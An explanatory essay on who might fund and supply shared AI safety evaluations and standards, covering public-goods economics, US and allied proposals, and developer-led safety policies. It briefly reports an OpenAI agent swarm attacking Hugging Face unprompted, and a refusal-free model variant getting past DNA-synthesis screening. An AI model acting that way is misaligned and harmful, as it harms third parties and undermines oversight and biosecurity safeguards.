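# Shared AI safety evaluations and standards supplied by one leading state or developer

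## What is shared, and why one actor might pay for it

Companies that train advanced AI models, and the governments that oversee them, need to know what a new model can do before it is released to the public. This requires tests, agreed methods for running them, and research into what can go wrong. The work is expensive to produce but fairly cheap to share, so one actor could pay for it and let everyone else use the results. That actor, the provider, would usually be the United States government or a leading AI company. The alternatives are joint provision, in which several states or companies share the cost, and several providers working in parallel.

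### A virology test with many users

Testing for biological weapons risk already relies partly on shared tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The test has 279 questions, of which 172 require the model to read an image, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which Beam's developers give the model's results on the text-only questions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to the test's designers, as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

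*2025 in Review*, by SecureBio's directors Mueller and Donoughe (2026), lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have cited SecureBio's tests in safety documents for major releases. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Red Team* that its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on the virology test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. The major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks model scores.

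So one body builds tests that many use, but the money comes from several sources. Mueller and Donoughe list a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and further grants from the "Foundation Model Forum" (presumably the Frontier Model Forum). SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers, holds a research contract with the US government's AI testing centre, and is part of a contract to supply biology tests to the European Union's AI Office. A single provider would replace all these funders, and anyone arguing for this arrangement has to explain why that provider would be willing to pay.

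### Evaluations, standards and safety research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. SecureBio tested both the abilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model a score of 68% on a test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship. In a separate safeguards test that SecureBio ran after the release, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

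A standard is an agreed written rule or method for testing, building or managing AI systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which it has expanded with practices of its own. In AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of evaluating language models, the US standards agency NIST argues that evaluators should state openly which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

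Safety research covers problems that have no reliable test or remedy yet. A recent American example is AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF, two federal research funders, announced with the government's testing centre. According to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, the programme pays universities to work on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (limiting the damage a misbehaving model can do) and robustness against deliberate attack.

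These kinds of work depend on one another. An evaluation score means little to an outsider without a standard for producing and reporting it. Anyone comparing two companies' scores has to know which questions each company used and what software the model ran in. Beam's developers, for example, warn that their text-only result does not represent performance on the full virology test, and SecureBio lists separate scores for GPT-5.6 Sol without Codex, the OpenAI software in which it otherwise ran the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests, to find out what the developers include and leave out.

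Ho and Berg looked at eight developers in mid-2025 and found that reporting was very uneven. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and a smaller related model. For xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, they could not tell whether anyone had run such tests. Except on published tests, they wrote, one could rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's evaluation. This difficulty in comparing models is a large part of the practical case for common tests, whoever pays for them.

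Standards also depend on tests. A rule that tells developers to hold back a model above some level of danger can't be applied until somebody has a test for that level, and working out what the test results mean takes research too. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology test is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. Mueller and Donoughe likewise call it an open question how scores translate into real-world risk. If a provider paid only for tests, somebody else would still have to work out how to interpret the scores.

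### Public goods, club goods and free riders

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can exclude people. Using a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can easily be excluded from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A club good is also not depleted by use, but its owner can exclude people, as with a satellite network or an academic journal. A private good, such as an oil reserve, is depleted by use, and its owner can exclude people.

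A published test method is close to a pure public good. Once SecureBio has published how it wrote and graded its virology questions, a ministry in any country can copy the approach without limiting SecureBio's own use of it. But a test no longer distinguishes between new models once they all pass it, and by June 2025 models had reached near-perfect scores on most of the publicly described biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. Somebody therefore has to keep paying for harder questions, even though the method itself is free.

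A secret test set is a club good. SecureBio keeps three of its biology tests out of public view, and any number of licensed developers can run the same questions without using them up, provided that nobody leaks them or trains a model on them. Secrecy serves safety as well as commercial interests, since a detailed question about a pathogen may give useful information to someone who would misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) similarly sorts information from biological testing into what developers should tell the public, disclose only within trusted networks of experts, or keep private. Governments have begun to set up similar arrangements. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models, meaning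 those at or near the highest current level of capability. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the NSA will run the benchmark and inform developers and researchers "as appropriate". The result of a secret test can still be a public good if the tester announces it, although outsiders have to take it on trust.

Of these examples, early access to an unreleased model is the least like a public good. OpenAI let SecureBio examine GPT-5.6 Sol before release with the company's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio also got a variant without the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, and this variant reliably found a known, though inconvenient, way past a commercial system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The version that OpenAI meant to launch refused the task, so a tester with only the public product would have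 learned less about what the model could do. Only OpenAI could have granted this access, and each extra tester takes up computing power, engineers' time and some of the days left before launch. Early access is therefore closer to a private good than to a club good.

States can ask developers for early access to models. The same order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Still, a provider could have tests but no models to run them on.

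A free rider benefits from a shared good without helping to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues apply the standard version of this idea to AI safety. A company that invests in safety bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and each company or country can hope to rely on the investments of others, so total investment is too low. The problem is smaller where a supplier can restrict access. The owner of a secret test can charge for its use, as SecureBio does, and a developer can trade early access for something it wants. Suppliers of published methods and open research can't charge for access, so the argument for a single generous payer matters most for those goods.

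### Why one large beneficiary might pay alone

Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave the classic account of when somebody will pay anyway, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). An actor will supply a shared good single-handed if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Write V for the value of the good to everyone together, F for the fraction of that value which goes to one actor, and C for the cost. The actor gains by paying alone whenever

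F × V > C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing programme costs $10 million and is worth $100 million to the world. If twenty actors share the value equally, each gains $5 million, which is half the programme's cost, so each waits for the others to pay. If one actor instead receives 40% of the value, it gains $40 million and comes out $30 million ahead after paying the full cost. It therefore has reason to fund the programme even if the others benefit without contributing.

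Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to supply it alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to states. They suggest that a great power might supply AI safety to the world for its own reasons, for example by setting and enforcing standards that also protect its technological lead. They also warn that great powers acting without coordination may intensify the race between them and undo part of the benefit.

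On this arithmetic, the large actor stops expanding the programme too early. If an extension costs another $10 million and is worth $20 million to the world but only $8 million to the large actor, the large actor declines. It also bears a disproportionate share of the cost, which Olson described as the exploitation of the great by the small. A lone provider can therefore be much better than none, yet supply less than its users need and resent paying for it.

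Olson's argument concerns one good at a time. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued more broadly that the world economy stays stable only if one country takes responsibility for stabilising it, for instance by keeping its market open to other countries' goods and lending when credit dries up elsewhere. He drew this from the years between the world wars, when in his view Britain was no longer able to do the job and the United States was unwilling. Robert Keohane, a political scientist who later disputed the idea, named it the theory of hegemonic stability in 1980. In its general form, the theory holds that international order and the public goods that come with it depend on one dominant state, the hegemon, being both able and willing to supply them.

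In Kindleberger's benign version of the theory, the leading country bears costs that others escape. In the coercive version, which owes more to the political scientist Robert Gilpin, the dominant state builds an order around its own preferences, supplies some public goods as part of the bargain, and uses its power to make others pay or obey. Both versions can produce the same shared test or standard, but they differ in who pays for it and whether users can refuse it.

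The US government's testing centre shows how easily the two mix. Its name has changed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been housed at NIST since November 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported the next day. On 29 September 2026, in the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, so in American official usage it does not mean a machine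 that surpasses human beings. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's current name but does not date the change.

CAISI's mandate includes the kind of work Kindleberger had in mind. Its staff develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, and evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks at public expense. They are also charged with representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and with working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A foreign government that adopts a CAISI method may get a useful tool for free, but it has reason to ask what else it is agreeing to.

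### From states to companies

The payer in Olson's inequality need not be a state. A leading developer with a large enough stake in the industry's reputation could find it worthwhile to pay for tests that its rivals use, since an accident with a rival's model may lead to regulation and lost customers for every developer. Whether any company's stake is that large is an empirical question. Blomquist and colleagues give the usual reason for doubt, which is that a company cannot capture most of what its safety spending is worth to others. A state can count benefits to its whole population and raise taxes to pay for them, while a company has to justify the spending to its investors.

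Hegemonic stability theory applies less well to a developer. A developer can attach conditions to its own products and contracts, but it has no lawful power to tax its rivals or make a foreign ministry comply, and its home government can overrule it. So the harsh version of the theory mostly doesn't apply, and neither does its account of how order gets enforced. The kind version partly applies, but the company would be supplying the tests that its own models must pass, a difficulty with no close parallel in Kindleberger's account of money. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too lightly or report too little, because a worrying result brings restrictions, and they suggest that third-party evaluations may deserve more trust for that reason.

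The comparison with money also overstates how big a provider needs to be. Stabilising the world economy took the resources of a great power, whereas SecureBio, funded by grants, licences and contracts, wrote biology tests that all the leading Western developers cite. This kind of work seems to be limited less by money than by expertise, access to unreleased models, and some authority to insist on that access. A developer has access to at least its own models, and a state can create that authority by law.

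Supporters of a state provider, a company provider and joint or several providers part ways over four questions:

- **Which work can one actor supply for everyone?** A test method may need only one excellent contributor (economists call this a best-shot good), while safe conduct may depend on the least careful developer (a weakest-link good).
- **Who pays, and who controls the work?** The answer bears on whether other states and companies can trust results that they did not produce.
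- **How does the provider get others to take part?** It can offer access and useful results, or it can make participation a condition of something that they need.
- **What happens when the provider weakens?** It may run out of money, lose its technical lead or simply lose interest, while others have come to depend on it.

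## The case for the United States as provider

Most of the companies whose models need testing are American. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leading frontier developers. All four come under US law, including DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. The largest cloud providers are also American, as is Nvidia, whose chips are the usual choice for training large models. Congress could require the developers to submit their models for testing before release. Other governments can ask to see a model or keep the finished product off their own markets, but they have little power over a system that is still inside an American data centre.

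The American state also has knowledge that private testers lack. Someone who grades a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon needs to know the right answer, which is a state secret. In the United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration told CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, to evaluate frontier models together with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The administration also argued that because American models lead, their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, a tester in Washington sees each new danger first and can best warn everyone else.

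The US can also offer chips and access to a very large market in return for safety rules, whereas a testing organisation such as SecureBio can offer only its tests. The US and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the total value of the chip supply chain, according to O'Keefe. TSMC in Taiwan makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that can build the lithography machines needed for them.

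The first two advantages look smaller in practice. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as "out ahead" in government oversight. The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to examine frontier models before deployment. Britain got this access largely without legal power over the companies, and hiring well-known researchers from the leading labs helped to build trust. The US has not used its own legal power much, since the executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give early access. On secret knowledge, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test models often lack authority and those with authority lack the capacity to test. No single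 American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation. The advantage in chips is harder to match, and the most ambitious proposals build on it.

Some supporters of an American provider want the US to use its technological lead to supply safety for everyone's benefit, while others want it to use tests and standards to help American technology prevail. One office can serve both aims for a long time, but they conflict when, for example, a foreign ministry adopts an American test method and uses it to approve a Chinese model. The first group would count that as a success, and the second would have mixed feelings at best.

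### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, holds the first view. He takes his title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's December 1953 address to the United Nations on how the US meant to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe wants the US and its allies to use their lead in AI in the same way, through an agreement with three commitments.

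The first is to regulate. Each member state would hold frontier models developed or deployed on its territory to consistent standards, which would cover only the risk of a global catastrophe. Models would be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment. If a model has none that pose this risk, it falls outside the agreement and each member may treat it as it likes. If it has any, there must be clear rules on whether and how the developer may release it, and O'Keefe expects that ordinary safeguards and law enforcement will often be enough. Governments would find the developers who need to take the test by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing power.

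Members that stand to gain most from frontier AI would also have to contribute to programmes that share the gains, especially with members in the Global South. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. He wants recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them, partly because some feel that similar programmes at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fell short of their promises. Sharing chips or a model's parameters would be risky, though, because a country could leave the agreement and keep them.

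The remaining commitment is to deny outsiders the means to build or obtain high-risk models. Members would protect model parameters against theft and coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They might extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and the parameters of dangerous models. O'Keefe compares the early form of this arrangement to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

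Each commitment makes the others easier to accept. The shared benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting members who regulate. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Members would instead negotiate standards, which a central organisation would publish and each government would write into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members such as the US would use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would mean losing access to frontier hardware and software.

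The scheme depends on a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but O'Keefe does not say who would write that test. He treats the content of the safety standards as an open question because researchers don't yet know how to solve all the problems the standards should cover. So the US would mainly press others to use a shared test, which someone would still have to write.

In JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student who supports the scheme asks what the US would gain by sharing its best technology. Poorer countries might take it and give nothing back, or even use it against the US and its allies. She answers that if the US holds back, China may make a similar offer and build its own alliance. O'Keefe likewise thinks that a credible promise of shared prosperity would serve American security as an alternative to Chinese development programmes. This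 answer is reasonable, but it weakens the plan's threat of expulsion. A better offer from China gives the US more reason to share, but it also means that an expelled member loses less. The student also worries that states left outside could learn to make their own chips and form a rival bloc, so she would invite countries that could become technologically independent even if they are not fully like-minded.

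### Four institutions that need one another

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works out a similar idea in more institutional detail. His proposal has four parts:

- **National regulation.** A company planning a training run above a threshold of computing power would notify its government in advance. The usual threshold at the time was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Later, the company might need a risk assessment or even approval before starting. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and regulators could hold back its release.
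- **An International AI Agency.** It would write common safeguards, check that companies and data centres follow them, and promote access to the benefits of AI. Belfield takes this double mandate from the IAEA.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may not export nuclear material to states that fail to comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.
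- **A US-led allied project.** The US, its allies and the leading Western companies would pool money to build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them.

National rules come first because they produce the notifications, test results and audits that the agency would harmonise and check. The agency would judge which countries comply, and without that judgement there would be no basis for deciding which countries could buy chips under the chip agreement. The chip agreement gives countries a reason to accept inspection, since the agency alone can only persuade. Belfield notes that advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, so a country can't stockpile them and then leave the agreement. The allied project would need the same chips, and might admit only countries that had joined the chip agreement. If the project passed trained models on to licensed companies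 in member states, the agency could oversee the transfer.

Shared evaluations come at the start of Belfield's plan. He expected the government AI safety institutes to test the GPT-5 generation of models in 2025, compare results and agree on best practice. Once several governments had written the same testing steps into their national rules, those steps would in effect be a standard. He suggests that the institutes might specialise, with one working on interpretability and another on how far models help people with biology. A group of national institutes would thus supply the tests, while the American contribution would be greatest in the chips and the joint project.

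Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven desirable properties. In his own judgment, the allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The low feasibility ranking matters because this project needs more money and trust than any other part of his proposal. All four parts assume that the best models will keep needing more computing power. If large training runs stopped bringing enough benefit, or better algorithms let developers get the same results with far fewer chips, the proposal would lose its effectiveness. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would then be "much less motivating".

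### Standards for American dominance

Some advocates of US leadership don't think the country should bind itself to any agreement. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that global AI safety depends on continued American leadership in innovation. They write that countries, and even people within one country, disagree about what makes a model "safe" or "fair". They add that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that illiberal governments would never be bound by a treaty. In their view, a treaty would therefore slow down the US while its rivals caught up. They accept that dialogue between governments is wise, but they see America's lead itself as the shared good it supplies.

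The Trump administration made a similar argument in its Action Plan of July 2025, writing in the introduction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" (reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025, with comments from the think tank's researchers). On this view, standards follow from market share, because countries that buy American systems get American rules with them.

Most of the plan's passages on evaluation concern domestic work. The plan directs CAISI to help write guidelines for federal agencies to test the systems they use, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to exchange methods. It also directs CAISI and the security agencies to build national security tests and keep them up to date. It calls for examining foreign rivals' systems for backdoors and checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The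 plan provides for publishing the censorship results where appropriate, but its passages on evaluation don't promise to share results on American models with allies.

Abroad, the administration wants to export hardware, models, software, applications and standards together "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The export deals must meet US-approved security requirements and standards. In bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, American officials are to argue for approaches that favour innovation and reflect American values, because the administration thinks too many of these bodies have pushed burdensome rules or come under Chinese influence. If allies sell adversaries what the US will not, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology.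 The plan contains no comparable threat for tests, and a country would mostly meet American standards by buying American products.

The plan's official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, also sets the goal of preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". That goal makes sense for chips and models, which give a rival an advantage, but less sense for a method of spotting a dangerous model. If a Chinese developer copied an American safety test and acted on the result, Americans would be safer too. The plan doesn't draw this distinction, so it leaves open which safety tools the US should give away.

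LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the plan's focus on having CAISI and other agencies set standards with industry, academia and civil society. But in CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Ian Reynolds finds that the plan never coherently connects testing at home with the aim of setting standards abroad. CAISI seems to have partly made that connection itself. In December 2025, it hosted members of the International Network, a group of government testing bodies, in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. NIST (2026) reports that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

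A better argument for the United States as provider than pride in American products comes from Scott and Pan (2026). In *Allies and partners*, they warn that if the US does not lead on AI safety, adversaries will fill the gap with standards that run counter to democratic government and individual rights. There is some support for this concern in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, where Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. Still, this is an argument for democratic standards, which several democracies could write together.

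### Sharing tests with allies

Scott and Pan wrote their chapter for the commission behind the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). The report concludes that "American strength scales with allies." The commissioners included people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, so companies with a direct interest in testing had input, although the report does not attribute its findings to any of them.

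Scott and Pan propose that the US and the UK, which regularly evaluate advanced models, share the results with other countries. Governments would then set up common channels for finding and analysing relevant results in real time. Scott and Pan would build on the International Network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as initial members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). They would open it to more countries whose digital ministries measure AI systems, and use the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for similar exchanges.

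Scott and Pan also want the US to write safety and security standards jointly with its allies and to promote them through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This departs from the Action Plan, in which the US approves the standards and others buy the products. They argue that a purely American package would put allies off. European governments already fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems to force a diplomatic concession, which increases demand for European alternatives. The American offer should therefore stress reliability over superiority and include technical controls that allies can verify themselves.

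CSIS's proposal is narrower and concerns military and diplomatic uses. Reynolds wants countries to agree on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). One would measure a model's tendency to recommend escalation in a crisis. Another would check that AI in a nuclear early-warning system works as expected and has safeguards against an accidental launch. Experts from a range of interested states would develop these tests, and the State Department could lead the effort. Reynolds sees a precedent in Cold War confidence-building measures, in which the US and the Soviet Union cooperated to lower the risk of a war neither wanted. Shared tests could attract rivals as well as allies, since China has its own reasons to want an American early-warning system to work. But a government might hide a system that performed badly, or stay away to avoid revealing what it has. Reynolds admits that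 someone will have to find creative ways to get states to take part.

### Who pays, who decides and what happens if the US weakens

The five proposals leave different gaps.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who controls | What draws others in | If the US weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | The biggest winners from AI fund the shared benefits; the budget of the central body is an open problem | Members negotiate standards and apply them at home | Chips, models and shared benefits, with the threat of expulsion | No plan, but China may need to join if it can make its own chips |
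| Belfield | The US, allies and companies share the project's costs; no budget for the agency | The agency sets safeguards; the US has the final say in the joint project | Access to advanced chips | No plan, but allies might build a project without the US |
| United States federal government | The US government, for its own tests | US agencies | American technology and export finance; tariffs against allies who undercut export controls | No plan |
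| Scott and Pan | No answer | The US and allies write standards together | Test results, market access and assurances of reliable supply | Contingency plans for disruption, but not for decline |
| CSIS | No answer | The US leads, with experts from other states | Mostly an open question | No plan |

The missing budgets matter less for the tests themselves than for the work that supports them. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year to contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan, and a properly equipped one $84 million. CAISI is therefore underfunded even for the minimal version, but the US could easily afford to close the gap. In terms of Olson's inequality, C is small and the American share of the benefit is large, so the shortfall suggests limited interest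 more than an inability to pay.

Belfield's joint project is much larger. He expects it to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and points out that several governments could borrow the money more easily than one. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined in three tiers that reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and when they could get the aircraft. He also mentions that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

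Allies that paid would not get a vote. Belfield thinks the US would make the decisions after informing or consulting them, because voting could lead to deadlock or leave the US in the minority. The clusters would be in the US, under American security. Allies could object or leave, which would give the US some reason to listen.

Belfield also suggests that if the US shut its allies out, they could in theory combine Dutch and East Asian chip production with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option, since the East Asian allies rely on the US for their defence. Nothing else in the five proposals comes as close to a plan for carrying on without the US, but Belfield intends it as leverage for getting into the American project.

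### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Atoms for Peace led to the IAEA in 1957, and the NPT followed in 1968. Scott and Pan note that 59 nuclear and non-nuclear states signed the treaty under American leadership. O'Keefe and Belfield both want to repeat this success with AI, which is in some respects easier to control. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have only one to three. Frontier training also needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

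The most obvious difference, as O'Keefe himself points out, is that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a ban on selling them hurts the buyer much more. McBride and Thierer add that nuclear controls had a clear goal and that the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Monitoring AI would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which they think companies and governments would refuse. The agreements with UK AISI have since weakened this objection for testers in a friendly country, but they do little to answer it between rivals.

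Critics have also argued that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, since training it takes chips and electricity that inspectors can see. McBride and Thierer expect the resources needed for training to become less of a barrier. Both views could be right, because the most advanced model may cost more each year while last year's abilities become cheaper to reproduce. Control over chips would then catch the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but miss many later ones.

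Defection is a greater risk with AI models than with nuclear materials, because a state can copy a model's parameters without limit, whereas it can only use up or return a shipment of uranium. The nuclear bargain sometimes failed even with physical goods. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the US, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. O'Keefe fears that badly designed benefit-sharing would lead to this kind of defection. The Indian case suggests that it is safer to provide access to a model over the internet, which the supplier can cut off, than to hand over the model itself.

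Critics also argue that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree on the dangers of frontier AI today. Belfield thinks there is more agreement than the critics claim, and that evaluations will supply evidence where it is missing. This is probably his paper's strongest argument for shared testing, because governments can start it before they accept any of the other institutions. Some critics say the IAEA has failed. He answers that most assessments are favourable and that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it.

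Some countries have long resented the NPT for dividing the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would invite the same complaint, for instance from the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. He responds that American export controls already divide the world, and that an agreement would at least give the excluded countries a way to regain access.

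Speed is a more serious problem. Belfield notes that the model agreement for IAEA inspections dates from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the agency began. He expected frontier models to arrive in large jumps every year or two, which would leave inspectors time to work. But the Atlantic Council commission counted about eighteen new frontier models in its eight months, or roughly one every two weeks. An agency that took as long as the IAEA to agree on its methods would be inspecting obsolete models.

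The Soviet Union was also a member of the nuclear agency from the start. Belfield thinks an AI agency of American allies without China is more likely, because China objects to the export controls and the United States fears espionage. O'Keefe leaves the question open, but he warns that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China builds its own chip industry and remains outside.

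## The case for a leading developer as provider

A leading developer already has the unreleased models that a government would have to ask for, along with the training records, computing power and staff who know where to look. New dangers also tend to appear first inside the company with the most capable model. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's. OpenAI's own staff could study the same material for as long as the company was willing to pay for the work.

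Companies can also act faster than governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly while AI advances quickly. Within four years, he points out, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In a later essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that because laws take time, companies should set standards together in the meantime.

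A leading developer also has a less obvious cost advantage. It has to build most of these tests for its own releases anyway, so the cost in Olson's inequality is only the extra cost of publishing and supporting them. Even a company that captures little of the general benefit may find this worthwhile. This advantage doesn't give the developer a reason to pay for work it doesn't need itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest version of the argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its example leads job candidates, customers and journalists to expect the same of its competitors. He thinks the leading company influences the others most, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts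 that the mechanism exists but thinks its benefits don't justify speeding up the field. He believes Anthropic's best practice is still far too weak, so its rivals will copy something inadequate while also racing harder.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. So for him, evaluations and standards supplied by companies are a way to start before the law requires testing. A leading developer could supply a safety policy that others copy, testing software that others run, or research that others apply.

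### Did other companies copy Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under it, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers or helping novices make biological weapons. Models that the tests place at a higher risk level need stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both also tie safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities.

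Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says that Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind and that the other leading companies "followed suit". The policies' order of publication and common structure fit this account. Amodei describes one way such copying could happen. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He gives no figures, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

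The companies also had common reasons to act, since they were building similar models and governments were asking all of them what they would do about the dangers. DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul AI summit, where 16 companies promised governments they would write such plans. In its statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the commitments of "over 16" companies and noted that its own policy had come first. Many of these companies would probably have written something without Anthropic's example, although the governments may have got the idea partly from Anthropic. Most plausibly, Anthropic supplied a template and political pressure gave the others a reason to use it, though the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

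Companies that copy a template also have to decide what to do when its author changes it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including "warning sign evaluations", before it trained models at the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and Obsolete found the policy then in force contained broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but no detailed warning-sign tests. A spokesperson said the 2023 version was outdated and an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026. A competitor could therefore claim to follow Anthropic's example while using a version weaker or stronger than the current one.

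### How Petri works

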